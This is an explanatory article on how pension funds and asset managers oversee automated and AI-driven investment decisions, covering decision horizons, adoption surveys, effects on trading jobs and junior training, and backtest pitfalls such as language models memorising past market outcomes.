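# Human Oversight of Automated Investment Decisions and the Shift from Trading to Strategy

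## Automated investing and the places people hold in it

Automated investing is the use of computer systems to make or carry out investment decisions. The oldest and most widespread form is automated execution, in which software turns a trade that somebody has already decided on into orders and fills them in the market. Newer systems also help make the decision by reading company accounts, forecasting returns and proposing what to buy, and they sometimes place the trade as well. Human oversight means setting limits on these systems, approving or blocking their proposals, watching them while they run, stopping them if necessary, and answering for what they did.

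A person's useful role depends on which decision the system makes. A long-term investor makes decisions on very different timescales. One change in top-level policy can lead, weeks later, to orders that last a few milliseconds.

### One decision, from the boardroom to the market

Suppose a pension portfolio holds $1 billion (the figures here are invented but ordinary in size). Its trustees have written an investment policy statement, which sets out the mandate, meaning the objectives, limits and permitted assets within which a manager or a system may invest. The trustees target a long-run return of 3 percent a year above inflation, forbid borrowing, and cap any single company at 2 percent of the portfolio.

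The next level below the mandate is the strategic asset allocation, the long-term division of the money among asset classes such as shares and bonds. The fund has held 55 percent in shares, 40 percent in bonds and 5 percent in cash. After a review, the trustees raise shares to 60 percent and cut bonds to 35 percent, moving $50 million from bonds to shares.

Somebody then has to choose a strategy for the $50 million. An index fund holding the whole market would work, but the investment staff prefer companies whose shares look cheap relative to their profits. Next they select and size the positions. They choose forty companies and allot $2 million, or 0.2 percent of the portfolio, to one of them, a machinery maker. At $40 a share, that means buying 50,000 shares.

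Execution comes last. Showing the market an order for 50,000 shares all at once could push up the price the buyer pays, so an algorithm splits it into, say, 250 orders of 200 shares and sends them out over the day.

Each stage has its own decision horizon, which is the time between a decision and the point at which anyone can judge its result.

| Stage | Decision in the example | Typical decision horizon |
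|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 percent above inflation, no borrowing, 2 percent cap per company | Ten years or more |
| Strategic asset allocation | Shares up from 55 to 60 percent | Five to ten years, often longer |
| Choice of strategy | Cheap companies instead of an index fund | Three to ten years |
| Selection and sizing | $2 million in the machinery maker | Months to a few years |
| Execution | 50,000 shares in 250 orders | Milliseconds for one order, about a day for the whole purchase |

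The upper rows are rules of thumb, and funds differ. For the bottom row, high-frequency trading needs to be distinguished from order-slicing algorithms. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) treats high-frequency trading as a subset of algorithmic trading. High-frequency firms place orders within tiny fractions of a second and mostly hold positions for less than a day. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2014), excluded order-slicing algorithms from the category because the institutions using them are building positions with far longer horizons. The pension fund is therefore still a long-term investor, even though a fast algorithm places its orders.

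### How execution left the trading floor

For most of the history of stock markets, two people had to agree on a trade, face to face on an exchange floor or over the telephone with a dealer. The New York Stock Exchange began to route orders to the floor electronically in the 1970s, but people there still made the trades. Electronic networks that matched buyers with sellers outside the exchanges spread in the 1990s. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney write that in US share trading, automated matching has mostly replaced making contracts by hand, and trading firms running algorithms have eclipsed the exchange specialists, the floor dealers who used to stand ready to buy and sell.

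Smaller price steps may have helped. In 2001 US markets cut the minimum step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, which narrowed dealers' margins and made trading cheaper for everyone else. Institutions increasingly handed large orders to algorithms that split them into smaller ones. Many of these algorithms aim to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value of the day's trades in a share divided by the number of shares traded. To track it, an algorithm needs a forecast of when trading will happen. If the forecast puts 12 percent of the day's volume in the first half hour, the algorithm sends out 12 percent of the order, here 6,000 shares, in that half hour, and so on until the close.

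Estimates of the share of trading done by algorithms depend on what is counted. Studies of US shares put high-frequency firms at 60 to 73 percent of volume in 2009 and about half in 2012. The research firm TABB Group looked at investors' own orders, which are closer to the pension fund's case, and found that Europeans sent 46 percent of them through algorithms or direct computer links to exchanges in 2012, and 51 percent in 2013. These figures are old and can't be added together. By early 2026, the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, treated it as settled that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions (*AI in Trading*, 2026).

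### What a person has specified in advance

Automated investment systems differ widely in how much they leave to the machine. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sorts them into three generations: the first automates the rule, the second the prediction, and the third the whole workflow. It helps an overseer to ask instead what a person had to decide beforehand.

In a fixed-rule trading algorithm, a programmer has written every condition and the response to it, such as to stop buying a machinery maker's shares if the price passes $41. Anyone who can read the code can work out what the algorithm will do in a given state of the market, though the programmer may not have thought of every state.

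With a statistical model, a person chooses the data, the quantity to predict and the type of model, and a fitting procedure calculates the numbers that relate the data to that quantity. Such a model might estimate next year's return for 2,000 companies from past prices and accounts. It produces a forecast or a score, and in Gong's account people remain responsible for interpreting it, checking it against the fund's constraints and deciding whether to act. Nobody specifies in advance how the model will respond to a market unlike its training data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raises this problem for neural networks, which can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions and leave a firm's risk managers unable to explain why the firm holds a position.

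An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as data feeds and order systems. A person specifies the goal, the tools and the limits, but not the steps. An agent told to find companies that suit the strategy might choose which filings to search, query a price database, run the statistical model above and draft a case for buying the machinery maker. Gong calls the agent's output a "decision object", which is a proposed trade packaged with its constraints, the reasoning behind it, and perhaps a confidence score and an estimate of risk.

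The FMSB prefers a spectrum, from plain regression to generative AI, to hard lines of this sort. It argues that risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the technique. That argument suits its members, who run these systems and would rather not face separate rules for AI. It is largely right, but it is an argument against labels such as "AI" and "non-AI" and has little bearing on who specified what. A sensible trustee would worry more about a simple model with full discretion over the $1 billion than about a deep neural network that forecasts trading volume for the next half hour.

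One decision can also pass through all three kinds of system. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes firms that use complex AI for slow analysis and feed its signal, along with other inputs, into a simple deterministic algorithm that trades. In the pension example, an agent could propose the machinery maker, a statistical model could forecast the day's volume, and fixed rules could send the orders. The FMSB describes a similar case, a VWAP algorithm in which AI only forecasts prices and volumes, and conventional code splits and schedules all the orders.

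### In, on and out of the loop

The kind of system does not determine the position a person holds in it. Three terms describe that position, and the pension fund's chain includes an example of each.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, as when the investment committee has to approve the $2 million purchase before anyone buys a share. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A trader who follows the 50,000-share order on a screen and can pause it is on the loop. A human is out of the loop when the system acts without approval or live supervision. For example, the fund might let a program trade index futures (contracts whose value follows a whole share index) overnight to bring shares back to 60 percent, with nobody on duty until morning.

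The term "human-in-the-loop" is used in different ways, so it proves little on its own. The Bank of England reported in 2025 that trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks ran them largely as rules-based systems with a "human-in-the-loop". But the Bank defines that term only as building AI systems with human input, which would cover many decisions that no person ever approves. Definitions of agents cause similar confusion. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, uses the term for systems that plan, reason and execute tasks with limited human oversight. That definition makes limited oversight part of being an agent, even though a system can be an agent and still send every proposal to a committee.

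Gong has a compact way to keep the two things apart. Write *D* for the decision object that an agent produces and *q* for the trade that reaches the market. Then

*q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*)

where *A*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent may act without approval, and *S*, on the same scale, measures how well supervisors can reconstruct what it did and step in. Λ stands for the approval rules, limits and checks that lie between proposal and trade. Gong offers this as a sketch and has not calibrated it to any market. It does show why two funds can run the same agent, receive the same proposal to buy the machinery maker, and behave quite differently: one buys within a second, the other waits for Thursday's committee.

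Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. The trader watching the 50,000-share order is on the loop for the order as a whole, but no trader could step in before the system finished trading the 137th slice of 200 shares, or before it chose which exchange to send that slice to.

The FMSB found in February 2026 that AI in trading works inside larger systems under human supervision, never with full autonomy, and that firms were not understood to be using generative AI in direct trading applications. Four months later, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so the two statements amount to one piece of evidence, and it comes from practitioners describing their own firms.

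### Speed of action and speed of feedback

In fast trading, people cannot approve each action. If the other thirty-nine purchases were split up as the machinery maker's was, the $50 million would become 10,000 small orders. A trader who spent five seconds on each would need almost fourteen hours, and by then prices would have moved and the market would have closed. People therefore have to apply their judgement beforehand, by setting limits. The usual ones, according to the FMSB, are price collars, which reject orders priced too far from the market, and caps on order size and positions. These limits operate outside any AI model and act on its output before an order reaches the market.

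Results, however, arrive quickly. By the evening the fund knows the average price it paid for its 50,000 shares and the day's VWAP. If it paid $40.02 against a VWAP of $40.00, the shortfall was $1,000 on a $2 million purchase. It can calculate the same measure for each of the other thirty-nine orders. Firms that trade all day collect evidence even faster. Virtu Financial, a high-frequency trading firm, reported in 2014 that it had made money on 1,277 of 1,278 trading days. Such a record shows that the system ordinarily works, though it cannot rule out a sudden disaster.

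Investment decisions that get fast feedback also tend to have good training data. The Bank of England names shares, foreign exchange and exchange-traded derivatives as markets with ample high-quality historical data, where prediction models have a clear target. Strategic asset allocation has no comparable data, because a fund may revise its allocation only a few times in a decade, each time under different economic conditions.

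The trustees can spend three months deciding whether to move from 55 to 60 percent in shares, get a second opinion, and probably lose little by the delay. But they won't learn quickly whether they decided well. If shares fall 20 percent in the following year while bonds stay flat, the move will have cost the fund $10 million. It may still have been sound, because the trustees made it for returns over ten years. A gain of $10 million in that first year would have been equally weak evidence about the decision.

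Now suppose that an AI agent had recommended the move and the trustees had blocked it, leaving them $10 million better off after that same year. They may have seen something the agent missed or they may have been lucky, and they can't tell which from one year's returns. By the time they have enough years of returns to tell, the fund will probably have replaced the agent several times, and some of the trustees will have retired. This makes it hard to judge the overseers as well as the system. A trader who keeps pausing a good execution algorithm will see the cost in the daily figures, but a committee that keeps blocking good allocation proposals could go on for years without finding out that they were good.

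The time available for approval is also less adequate than it looks. An agent may take thousands of steps to reach one proposal, choosing which filings to open and which numbers to carry forward, and the committee sees only the result. Breeden, speaking of agents in trading and payments, judged that relying on a human in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic". Staff can still check some parts of a slow decision in a few minutes, such as whether a proposed holding respects the 2 percent cap or whether a revenue figure matches the company's accounts. These checks catch breaches and factual errors, but they don't show whether shares will beat bonds over ten years.

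## Dividing the work between people and machines

Staff can check some parts of an investment decision and not others, so an overseer first has to break the work into separate decisions. The overseer should list each one and record whether the system prepares, proposes or takes it. A system prepares a decision when it gathers and analyses material but leaves a person to work out what to do. It proposes a decision when it names a specific action, such as buying $2 million of the machinery maker, which a person then approves or refuses. It takes a decision when the action goes ahead without anyone's prior approval.

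Whether an agent has proposed a purchase or decided on it depends on what happens if nobody responds. If the purchase waits until the investment committee approves it, the agent has only proposed it. If the purchase goes through after 24 hours without an objection, the agent has made the decision, even if the fund's documents call this committee approval.

The list should also include rejections. Suppose the fund's agent screens 2,000 companies and passes sixty to the staff, who choose forty. People have approved every purchase, but the agent has rejected 1,940 companies on its own. If it wrongly drops every company that files its accounts in an unusual format, the committee won't discover the error by studying the remaining sixty. Someone would have to read a random sample of the rejected companies.

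The table below gives such a list for the pension fund. The fund's entries are invented. The last column describes asset managers in 2026. It draws on a survey by the consultancy Mercer, as summarised in InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026), and on a professional event described in Philp's *AI in Investment Management*.

| Stage | System's part at the pension fund | If nobody answers | Common practice in 2026 |
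|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prepares: shows how other limits would have affected past results | The old mandate stands | People decide; little survey evidence on AI's part |
| Strategic asset allocation | Prepares: compares forecasts for 55 and 60 percent in shares | The old allocation stands | People decide; little survey evidence on AI's part |
| Choice of strategy | Prepares: compares cheap companies with an index fund | The money stays in bonds | AI often helps with research and market trends |
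| Selection and sizing | Proposes: names forty companies and an amount for each | The fund buys nothing | AI often supplies ideas and signals, and rarely builds the portfolio |
| Execution | Takes: splits and sends the orders | Orders continue until filled or the market closes | Conventional algorithms are widespread, AI much rarer |

At the March 2026 event for London's investment community, Simon Legrand-Green of the consultancy WTW gave examples from several stages of the investment process. To generate signals, firms use language models to compare the tone of a company's prepared remarks with that of its answers to analysts' questions. In portfolio construction, they usually phase in a new model gradually until they trust its results. In trading, AI tools speed up the choice of order settings.

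In the execution row, managers report little AI even though machines do the most at this stage. This is probably because Mercer asked about AI, and a VWAP algorithm running on fixed rules doesn't count as AI. A trustee who asks a manager only about its AI will therefore miss much of its automation.

### What the adoption surveys counted

Mercer, which advises pension funds and other institutions and assesses asset managers for them, surveyed 131 managers around the world in February and March 2026. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports that 55 percent had integrated AI into at least one investment process and another 27 percent were piloting it. Sixty-eight percent used AI as a partner that provided insight and analysis, while only 5 percent gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Mercer's *Moving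 Beyond the AI Pitch* puts the last two figures at 69 percent for use as a "co-pilot" and 6 percent for decision-making. Mercer doesn't explain the discrepancy, but in a sample this small, a difference of one firm in each category could account for it.

Asked about measurable benefits, 69 percent of managers cited greater efficiency and 8 percent, or ten or eleven firms, cited better returns. These answers are self-reported, and most of the managers would like Mercer to recommend them, so they have a reason to talk up their use of AI and perhaps also to stress that people remain in charge. The next section discusses testing the claims of better returns.

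The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, covers a much wider group that includes banks and insurers. Firms had until 31 July to respond, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and the results came out in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 responding firms completed the full survey, and 80 percent of those had deployed AI agents. The same share used agents to support decisions, 46 percent had agents that executed actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, which needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with limited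 real-time human involvement. Firms could report several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

The 46 percent matters more to an overseer than the 2 percent that commentators have mostly picked out. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules, without anyone approving each action beforehand, takes decisions in the sense used above. Many of those decisions may be trivial, since the most widespread agents were for office productivity and coding. Even including their plans for the next year, no more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that all these figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

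KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys senior executives at US asset managers and private equity firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The reported share of these organisations deploying AI agents has varied sharply from quarter to quarter. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) reported 24 percent for the last quarter of 2025. KPMG reported 39 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and said deployment had crossed "the tipping point". For the second quarter, it reported 19 percent, with another 52 percent running pilots.

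Large firms are unlikely to have dismantled half their agents in three months. The second-quarter edition had 100 respondents from the industry. If the previous one had about as many, and both were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 6 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point fall. A change in who answered, or in what they counted as deployment, is more plausible. The definition of deployment does look loose. The edition that reports 24 percent deploying agents also reports that 65 percent "have deployed" them in risk functions. KPMG's cross-industry results for the third quarter describe the same 62 percent both as organisations deploying agents and as organisations "building, testing, or deploying" them. These surveys can't show whether deployment in asset management is rising or falling.

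### Using an agent and letting it decide

Much of the gap between high figures for the use of AI agents and low figures for their authority to act alone comes from whether a survey counts firms or use cases. Suppose the pension fund's manager runs twenty agents. Twelve draft research, seven write code, and one may trade index futures by itself within a limit. A survey of firms counts the manager both as a firm that uses agents and as one that lets an agent act alone. A survey of use cases counts nineteen of its uses as support and one, or 5 percent, as autonomous. If the manager switches off the futures agent, it still counts as a firm that uses agents, but it has no autonomous use to count in either survey.

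The Bank of England's figures are easy to confuse in this way. In its 2024 survey, The Stack reported, 2 percent of use cases involved fully autonomous decision-making. The 2 percent in 2026 refers to firms, not use cases, so the match is a coincidence and can't show that autonomy stood still.

Mercer's 5 percent figure also depends on wording, because it covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous" authority over recommendations as well as trades. A manager whose system recommends purchases to a committee could reasonably choose that category or call the system a partner that provides analysis. Someone comparing two managers would learn more by asking what happens when nobody responds to the system.

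Even with perfect definitions, a gap would remain because firms have been slow to hand over authority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a *Financial Times* report, says JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself. This restriction presumably doesn't cover their conventional trading algorithms, since firms of that size could hardly trade without them.

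Doubts about the quality of AI's decisions only partly explain why firms delegate so little to it. In Mercer's survey, 69 percent of managers named the quality of data or access to it as a barrier to wider use, and 59 percent named regulation or compliance. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, describes cautious risk departments that may delay deployment, partly because they lack AI expertise and partly because they want to demonstrate compliance. The participants disagreed about whether that much caution was desirable. Low delegation therefore doesn't prove that firms have tested AI's judgement and found it inadequate, and some of the obstacles could disappear even if that judgement doesn't improve.

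Private investors are also more willing to get help from AI than to delegate to it. The FCA says that 80 percent of investors aged 18 to 40 with limited experience have turned to AI for help, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In research for the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, only a fifth of UK adults said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals set beforehand. The two figures cover different groups, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the gap.

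### Three degrees of delegation in practice

At the March event, Carlos Salas described a project in which a system prepares decisions and people make the final ones. An analyst at a small investment firm periodically searched for warning signs about the small companies in a portfolio, such as news that threatened a company's business. Salas's team built an agent that gathers news, filters it and uses a language model to look for these signs. Fixed rules constrain the agent, and the team adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms. The analyst reads the results in a web application or a spreadsheet. Salas reported that one analysis now took half an hour instead of over 40 hours and that the firm could run it daily. He delivered the project himself, and Philp's account doesn't include figures for how many real warning signs the old and new methods caught.

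Larger firms also depend on staff who are willing to use the tools. Charlie Flanagan, chief AI officer of the hedge fund firm Balyasny Asset Management, said that even the best systems wouldn't be productive if employees didn't know how to use them or didn't trust the output, according to The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*. His remark fits a firm where people work with systems that prepare or propose decisions, but it doesn't by itself establish who makes the final decision on a trade at Balyasny.

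A fund launched in the summer of 2026 goes much further, according to its sponsor, Ai Funds. The High Conviction US Equity AI-Managed ETF (HIAI) is an exchange-traded fund, meaning its shares trade on a stock exchange. Ai Funds runs it with an in-house agent named BAILA. The company's chief executive, Tal Schwartz, told The Daily Upside that the AI makes the decisions itself, whereas most products sold as "AI-powered" only make suggestions to a person.

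The fund's launch is public record, but the claim that no person decides comes from the man selling the fund. To check it, an outsider would need to compare the agent's logged decisions with the fund's actual trades and look for any that a person changed, delayed or blocked. Even if the claim is true, BAILA makes only some of the decisions in the table. People decided that the fund would hold US shares and concentrate on a limited number of them, as its name indicates. An investor who buys HIAI also makes an allocation decision without the agent. If the pension fund put $10 million into it, the trustees would delegate selection and sizing for 1 percent of their portfolio.

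Private investors can now delegate at least as much to general-purpose agents. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Hindustan Times says several brokerages, including Robinhood and Webull, have features that connect a customer's account to agents such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex. The agent can then buy and sell by itself. One customer, Colin Edsman, runs several agents from his laptop. One looks for promising shares and funds, another reviews open positions before the market closes, and a third writes a weekly performance report.

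Robinhood keeps the portfolios that agents manage in a separate account, which limits how much money an agent can reach, and notifies the customer of every trade. The notifications are a weaker safeguard because they aren't requests for approval. They put the customer on the loop only if he reads them in time to intervene, and much of the appeal of using an agent is that customers don't have to watch the market. Even with no change to the software, a customer who ignores his phone for a day is out of the loop.

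Moomoo, another brokerage, introduced trading by agents in April 2026. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated that agents could execute about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of the year. But McDonald has a product to promote, and a few very active accounts could dominate trading volume. Customers' accounts of their successes are weaker evidence still, because people with large losses are less likely to volunteer for such an article. One 19-year-old said his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, and that a single trade in options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price) had returned over 500 percent.

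### What traders and researchers do now

Before algorithms, an execution trader's job was largely to find someone to take the other side of a trade. If a portfolio manager ordered 50,000 shares, for example, the trader judged how quickly to buy, bargained with dealers and floor brokers over the price, and tried to keep others in the market from guessing how much more the fund wanted.

For heavily traded shares, software now does nearly all of that. The trader picks an algorithm, sets a price limit and a finishing time, watches its progress and steps in if, say, the exchange suspends trading in the share. Traders still negotiate, mainly when an order is very large or the security rarely trades. If Legrand-Green's description of trading tools is right, choosing the settings is also becoming partly automatic, though it had seemed the part of the job most likely to stay with people.

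The change came later in bonds. In *How money managers are transforming AI solutions from experimental to practical* (2026), Liam O'Sullivan, a principal at the Canadian firm RP Investment Advisors, recalled that when the firm began in 2009, portfolio managers read through dealers' price lists and wrote possible trades on the back of an envelope, along with a calculation of how each would affect the portfolio. Computers do that kind of search and arithmetic easily, and the portfolio manager still chooses among the trades they find.

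Quantitative researchers, who look for statistical patterns that predict returns, used to spend much of their time writing code and testing one idea after another on past data. AI now speeds up the testing. According to Legrand-Green, speed matters commercially because new models quickly lose their ability to earn extra returns. A researcher who once tested five ideas in a month might now test several hundred, and so spend more time deciding which ideas are worth testing and discarding those that succeeded by luck.

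Don Cody, the founder of Global Macro Asset Management, told The Daily Upside that, in his experience, work at small firms that once needed a team of analysts now takes an afternoon. He said AI can produce a hundred strategies in a day but can't predict which one will survive conditions nobody has seen before. If he is right, AI makes strategies quicker to produce but adds to the work of choosing between them.

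### Promotion or fewer jobs

In the optimistic account of these changes, machines take over the routine work and the people who used to do it turn to strategy. Executives seem to expect something like this. In KPMG's survey for the first quarter of 2026, 75 percent of leaders in asset management and private equity expected people primarily to manage and direct AI agents within two to three years. But they were describing the kind of work people would do, and a firm could have everyone in a department doing that work while employing half as many people there as before.

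Salas's red-flag project shows why saved hours don't translate directly into lost jobs. Philp's account doesn't say how often the analyst ran the old 40-hour search, so the total saving is unknown. If the analyst ran it four times a year, it took 160 hours. A half-hour search on each of 250 working days takes 125 hours, so the firm would get far more frequent warnings while saving only 35 hours of the analyst's time. If the old search was monthly, the total would fall from 480 hours to 125, and the firm would have more than two months of an analyst's time to use elsewhere or stop paying for.

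The small number of senior jobs is a harder problem for the optimistic account. Suppose the firm managing the pension fund employs four traders, twelve junior analysts, four portfolio managers and two asset allocation advisers. If agents take over half the work of the traders and junior analysts, they free the equivalent of eight people. The fund revises its strategic asset allocation only a few times in a decade, so it does not need eight more advisers. Some of the eight could check the agents' work or study companies that the firm used to ignore. The firm will have jobs for the rest only if it attracts more money or offers more products.

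There seem to be too few new specialist jobs to absorb displaced traders, who may not qualify for them in any case. In KPMG's first-quarter survey, 78 percent of leaders said they were recruiting for new roles such as AI architects. But 57 percent of the managers in Mercer's survey had only one to five full-time employees in the investment team dedicated to developing, implementing or overseeing AI.

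Employment across the industry could reasonably hold up even as individual desks shrink. If a small firm can do in an afternoon what used to take a team of analysts, more small firms may open, and each will need someone to choose its strategy. Cheaper research could also make it worthwhile to follow thousands of companies that no analyst covers now.

The available hiring figures offer little help in deciding between these accounts because they reveal little about how many people firms hire. In KPMG's survey for the last quarter of 2025, 71 percent of leaders said AI agents had changed their approach to hiring entry-level staff, and in the following quarter 77 percent did. A firm could answer yes because it hired half as many juniors or because it hired the same number but looked for different skills. In the later survey, 97 percent of leaders thought adaptability and continuous learning mattered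 more than technical or programming ability for entry-level employees who work with agents. This suggests that many firms are changing whom they hire, but it doesn't show whether they are changing how many people they hire. The survey's editions are also too inconsistent on other matters to draw conclusions from the rise from 71 to 77 percent.

A proper test would count traders and junior analysts at the same firms before and after they adopted these systems, compare the counts with the assets each firm managed, and track what work the people who left found. KPMG's surveys contain no such counts. Firms seem more likely than not to need fewer people for routine trading and screening per billion dollars they manage, because the hours per task have fallen so far and there are so few senior posts. This estimate does not support a forecast of total employment.

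### Where the next strategists come from

Doing research also trains junior analysts. An analyst who spends a week on the machinery maker's accounts produces a report for the committee and learns how a company can book revenue too early, how optimistic managers describe a bad year, and which of her assumptions a senior colleague will challenge. Fifteen years later she may sit on the committee herself. If an agent drafts the report in ten minutes instead, no analyst gets this training.

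This matters most for slow decisions such as asset allocation, where results come too late and too rarely for anyone to learn the job from them. Senior people learned much of what they know about such decisions by working through many smaller cases as junior analysts and having someone experienced correct them.

The industry's training programmes mostly teach employees to use AI in their roles rather than to judge investments. Every leader in KPMG's first-quarter survey reported training the current workforce for AI, and 56 percent of managers in Mercer's survey had a dedicated programme or platform for this. An employee can complete such a course and become good at instructing an agent without learning to judge whether a machinery maker's shares are cheap. That judgement matters when the agent is wrong. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 41 percent of leaders named human oversight skills,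 such as judging outputs and knowing when to escalate, among the biggest challenges in deploying agents.

Junior analysts might also learn faster with agents than without them. If software collects the figures, an analyst can work through fifty companies in the time that ten used to take, and can ask for an explanation of anything she doesn't understand. Analysts probably learned less from copying numbers out of annual reports into spreadsheets than those who did it tend to think. The benefit depends on whether she forms her own view before she reads the agent's. If she only approves finished reports, she gets less practice at judgement even though she sees more companies.

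Firms could protect that practice. The pension fund's manager might have each junior analyse one company in ten without the agent, write down a recommendation, and then review with a portfolio manager how it differs from the agent's. At two days per company, an analyst who covers forty companies a year would spend eight working days a year on this. Juniors could also revisit past allocation decisions using only the information available at the time, and argue for a choice in front of people who lived through the result. Both exercises borrow from ordinary professional training, but neither has a record in AI-assisted investment firms to show how much of the old apprenticeship it replaces.

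Managers are tempted to skip training junior analysts because of the cost. The manager pays now, a competitor may hire the analyst in five years, and clients who compare fees this year won't see the benefit. A manager that stops training juniors can rely on its present staff's experience for a long time, and its clients may notice the shortage only when those people retire. Trustees who expect to need human strategists in the 2040s would have to ask today how their manager is training them, and probably pay for part of the training.

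## Testing whether a system can be trusted with a decision

Suppose the pension fund's manager asks the trustees to let the agent that proposes forty companies buy them without waiting for the investment committee. The trustees should want evidence that the agent chooses well. A cautious firm collects that evidence in four stages. It starts with a backtest, which simulates the system's trades on historical data. It then moves to paper trading, in which the system trades imaginary money at live prices. In the third stage, the firm gives the system a small amount of real money, and in the fourth it raises the amount in steps if nothing has gone wrong.

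| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | That a strategy would have lost money or broken the mandate in past markets | That it will make money in future |
| Paper trading | How the system handles events that nobody knew about in advance; faults in its data | The prices the fund would really have paid |
| Small live allocation, say $5 million | Real trading costs at that size; faults in sending orders | Costs at $50 million |
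| Gradual expansion to $50 million | How costs rise with size | Skill, unless it goes on for many years |

### Backtests

In a backtest, the firm gives the system only the information available on a past date, records what it would have bought, calculates the profit from later prices, and then repeats this for the next date. A computer can get through thirty years of markets in hours, so the firm can reject a bad strategy quickly. If a strategy would have put a tenth of the portfolio into one company in 2008, the trustees learn that it can break their 2 percent cap without losing any money to find out.

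A good backtest result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because backtests can overstate returns. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways this happens. Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist, which leaves out the ones that went bankrupt. Look-ahead bias comes from using information that nobody had at the time of the simulated trade. Data-snooping bias comes from testing idea after idea on the same data until one works.

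Even careful people can miss look-ahead bias. A 2023 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics* claimed that machine learning could pick mutual funds that beat their benchmarks by 2.4 percent a year after costs. Swedroe reports in *Machine Learning Can’t Pick Winning Funds* that other researchers repeated the analysis two years later and traced the result to a coding error. According to the investment adviser IFA, one misplaced character gave the model February's returns before it chose its funds for February. The journal's reviewers missed the error. Trustees can't be expected to find such an error themselves, but they can ask whether anyone outside the team that built the system has rerun the code.

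Even a backtest without errors can count profits that no fund could have collected. Avramov and colleagues found that much of the profit in their machine-learning portfolios came from very small companies, The Wall Street Journal reported. When they kept to shares that were relatively easy and cheap to trade, more than half of the profit disappeared, even before trading costs. In other research that Swedroe describes, one trading signal contributed 0.41 percentage points before trading costs and 0.03 after them. Most of the benefit of machine learning also vanished when the portfolios could no longer sell short (sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price). A pension fund that only buys shares would therefore have gained little.

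### Training data that contains the answers

Language models add a problem that careful coding can't fix. A model trained on data up to the end of 2023 has learned from many articles about the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed. Even if the firm withholds every document dated after 1 March 2020, the model may still "forecast" the recovery using what it learned in training.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure this. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". With no news to reason from, any confident answer had to come from its training. The researchers defined what they call lookahead propensity as

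LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

where each *P* is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. On 29 July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318 percent after the company announced a $765 million government loan. Asked about that date, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

Average LAP was well above zero for the years before the model's training cutoff in December 2023, and it fell almost to zero in 2024. Gao and colleagues then had the model predict the next day's returns from news headlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the link between prediction and return by about a third, but this effect disappeared in 2024. Some of the model's apparent foresight was therefore memory, although the test doesn't show that all of it was.

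*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of five published trading agents before and after a training cutoff. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and traded over two quarters of 2021 and two quarters of 2024. The market rose by between 13 and 14 percent in each period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51 to 62 percent lower in the later one. This suggests that memory may have helped the agents in the earlier period, but half a year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, and the five tests aren't independent because the agents share a model and a market. The paper's quiz of three leading models is better evidence of memory. The models answered 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023, and the average score was above 85 percent for every type of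 question.

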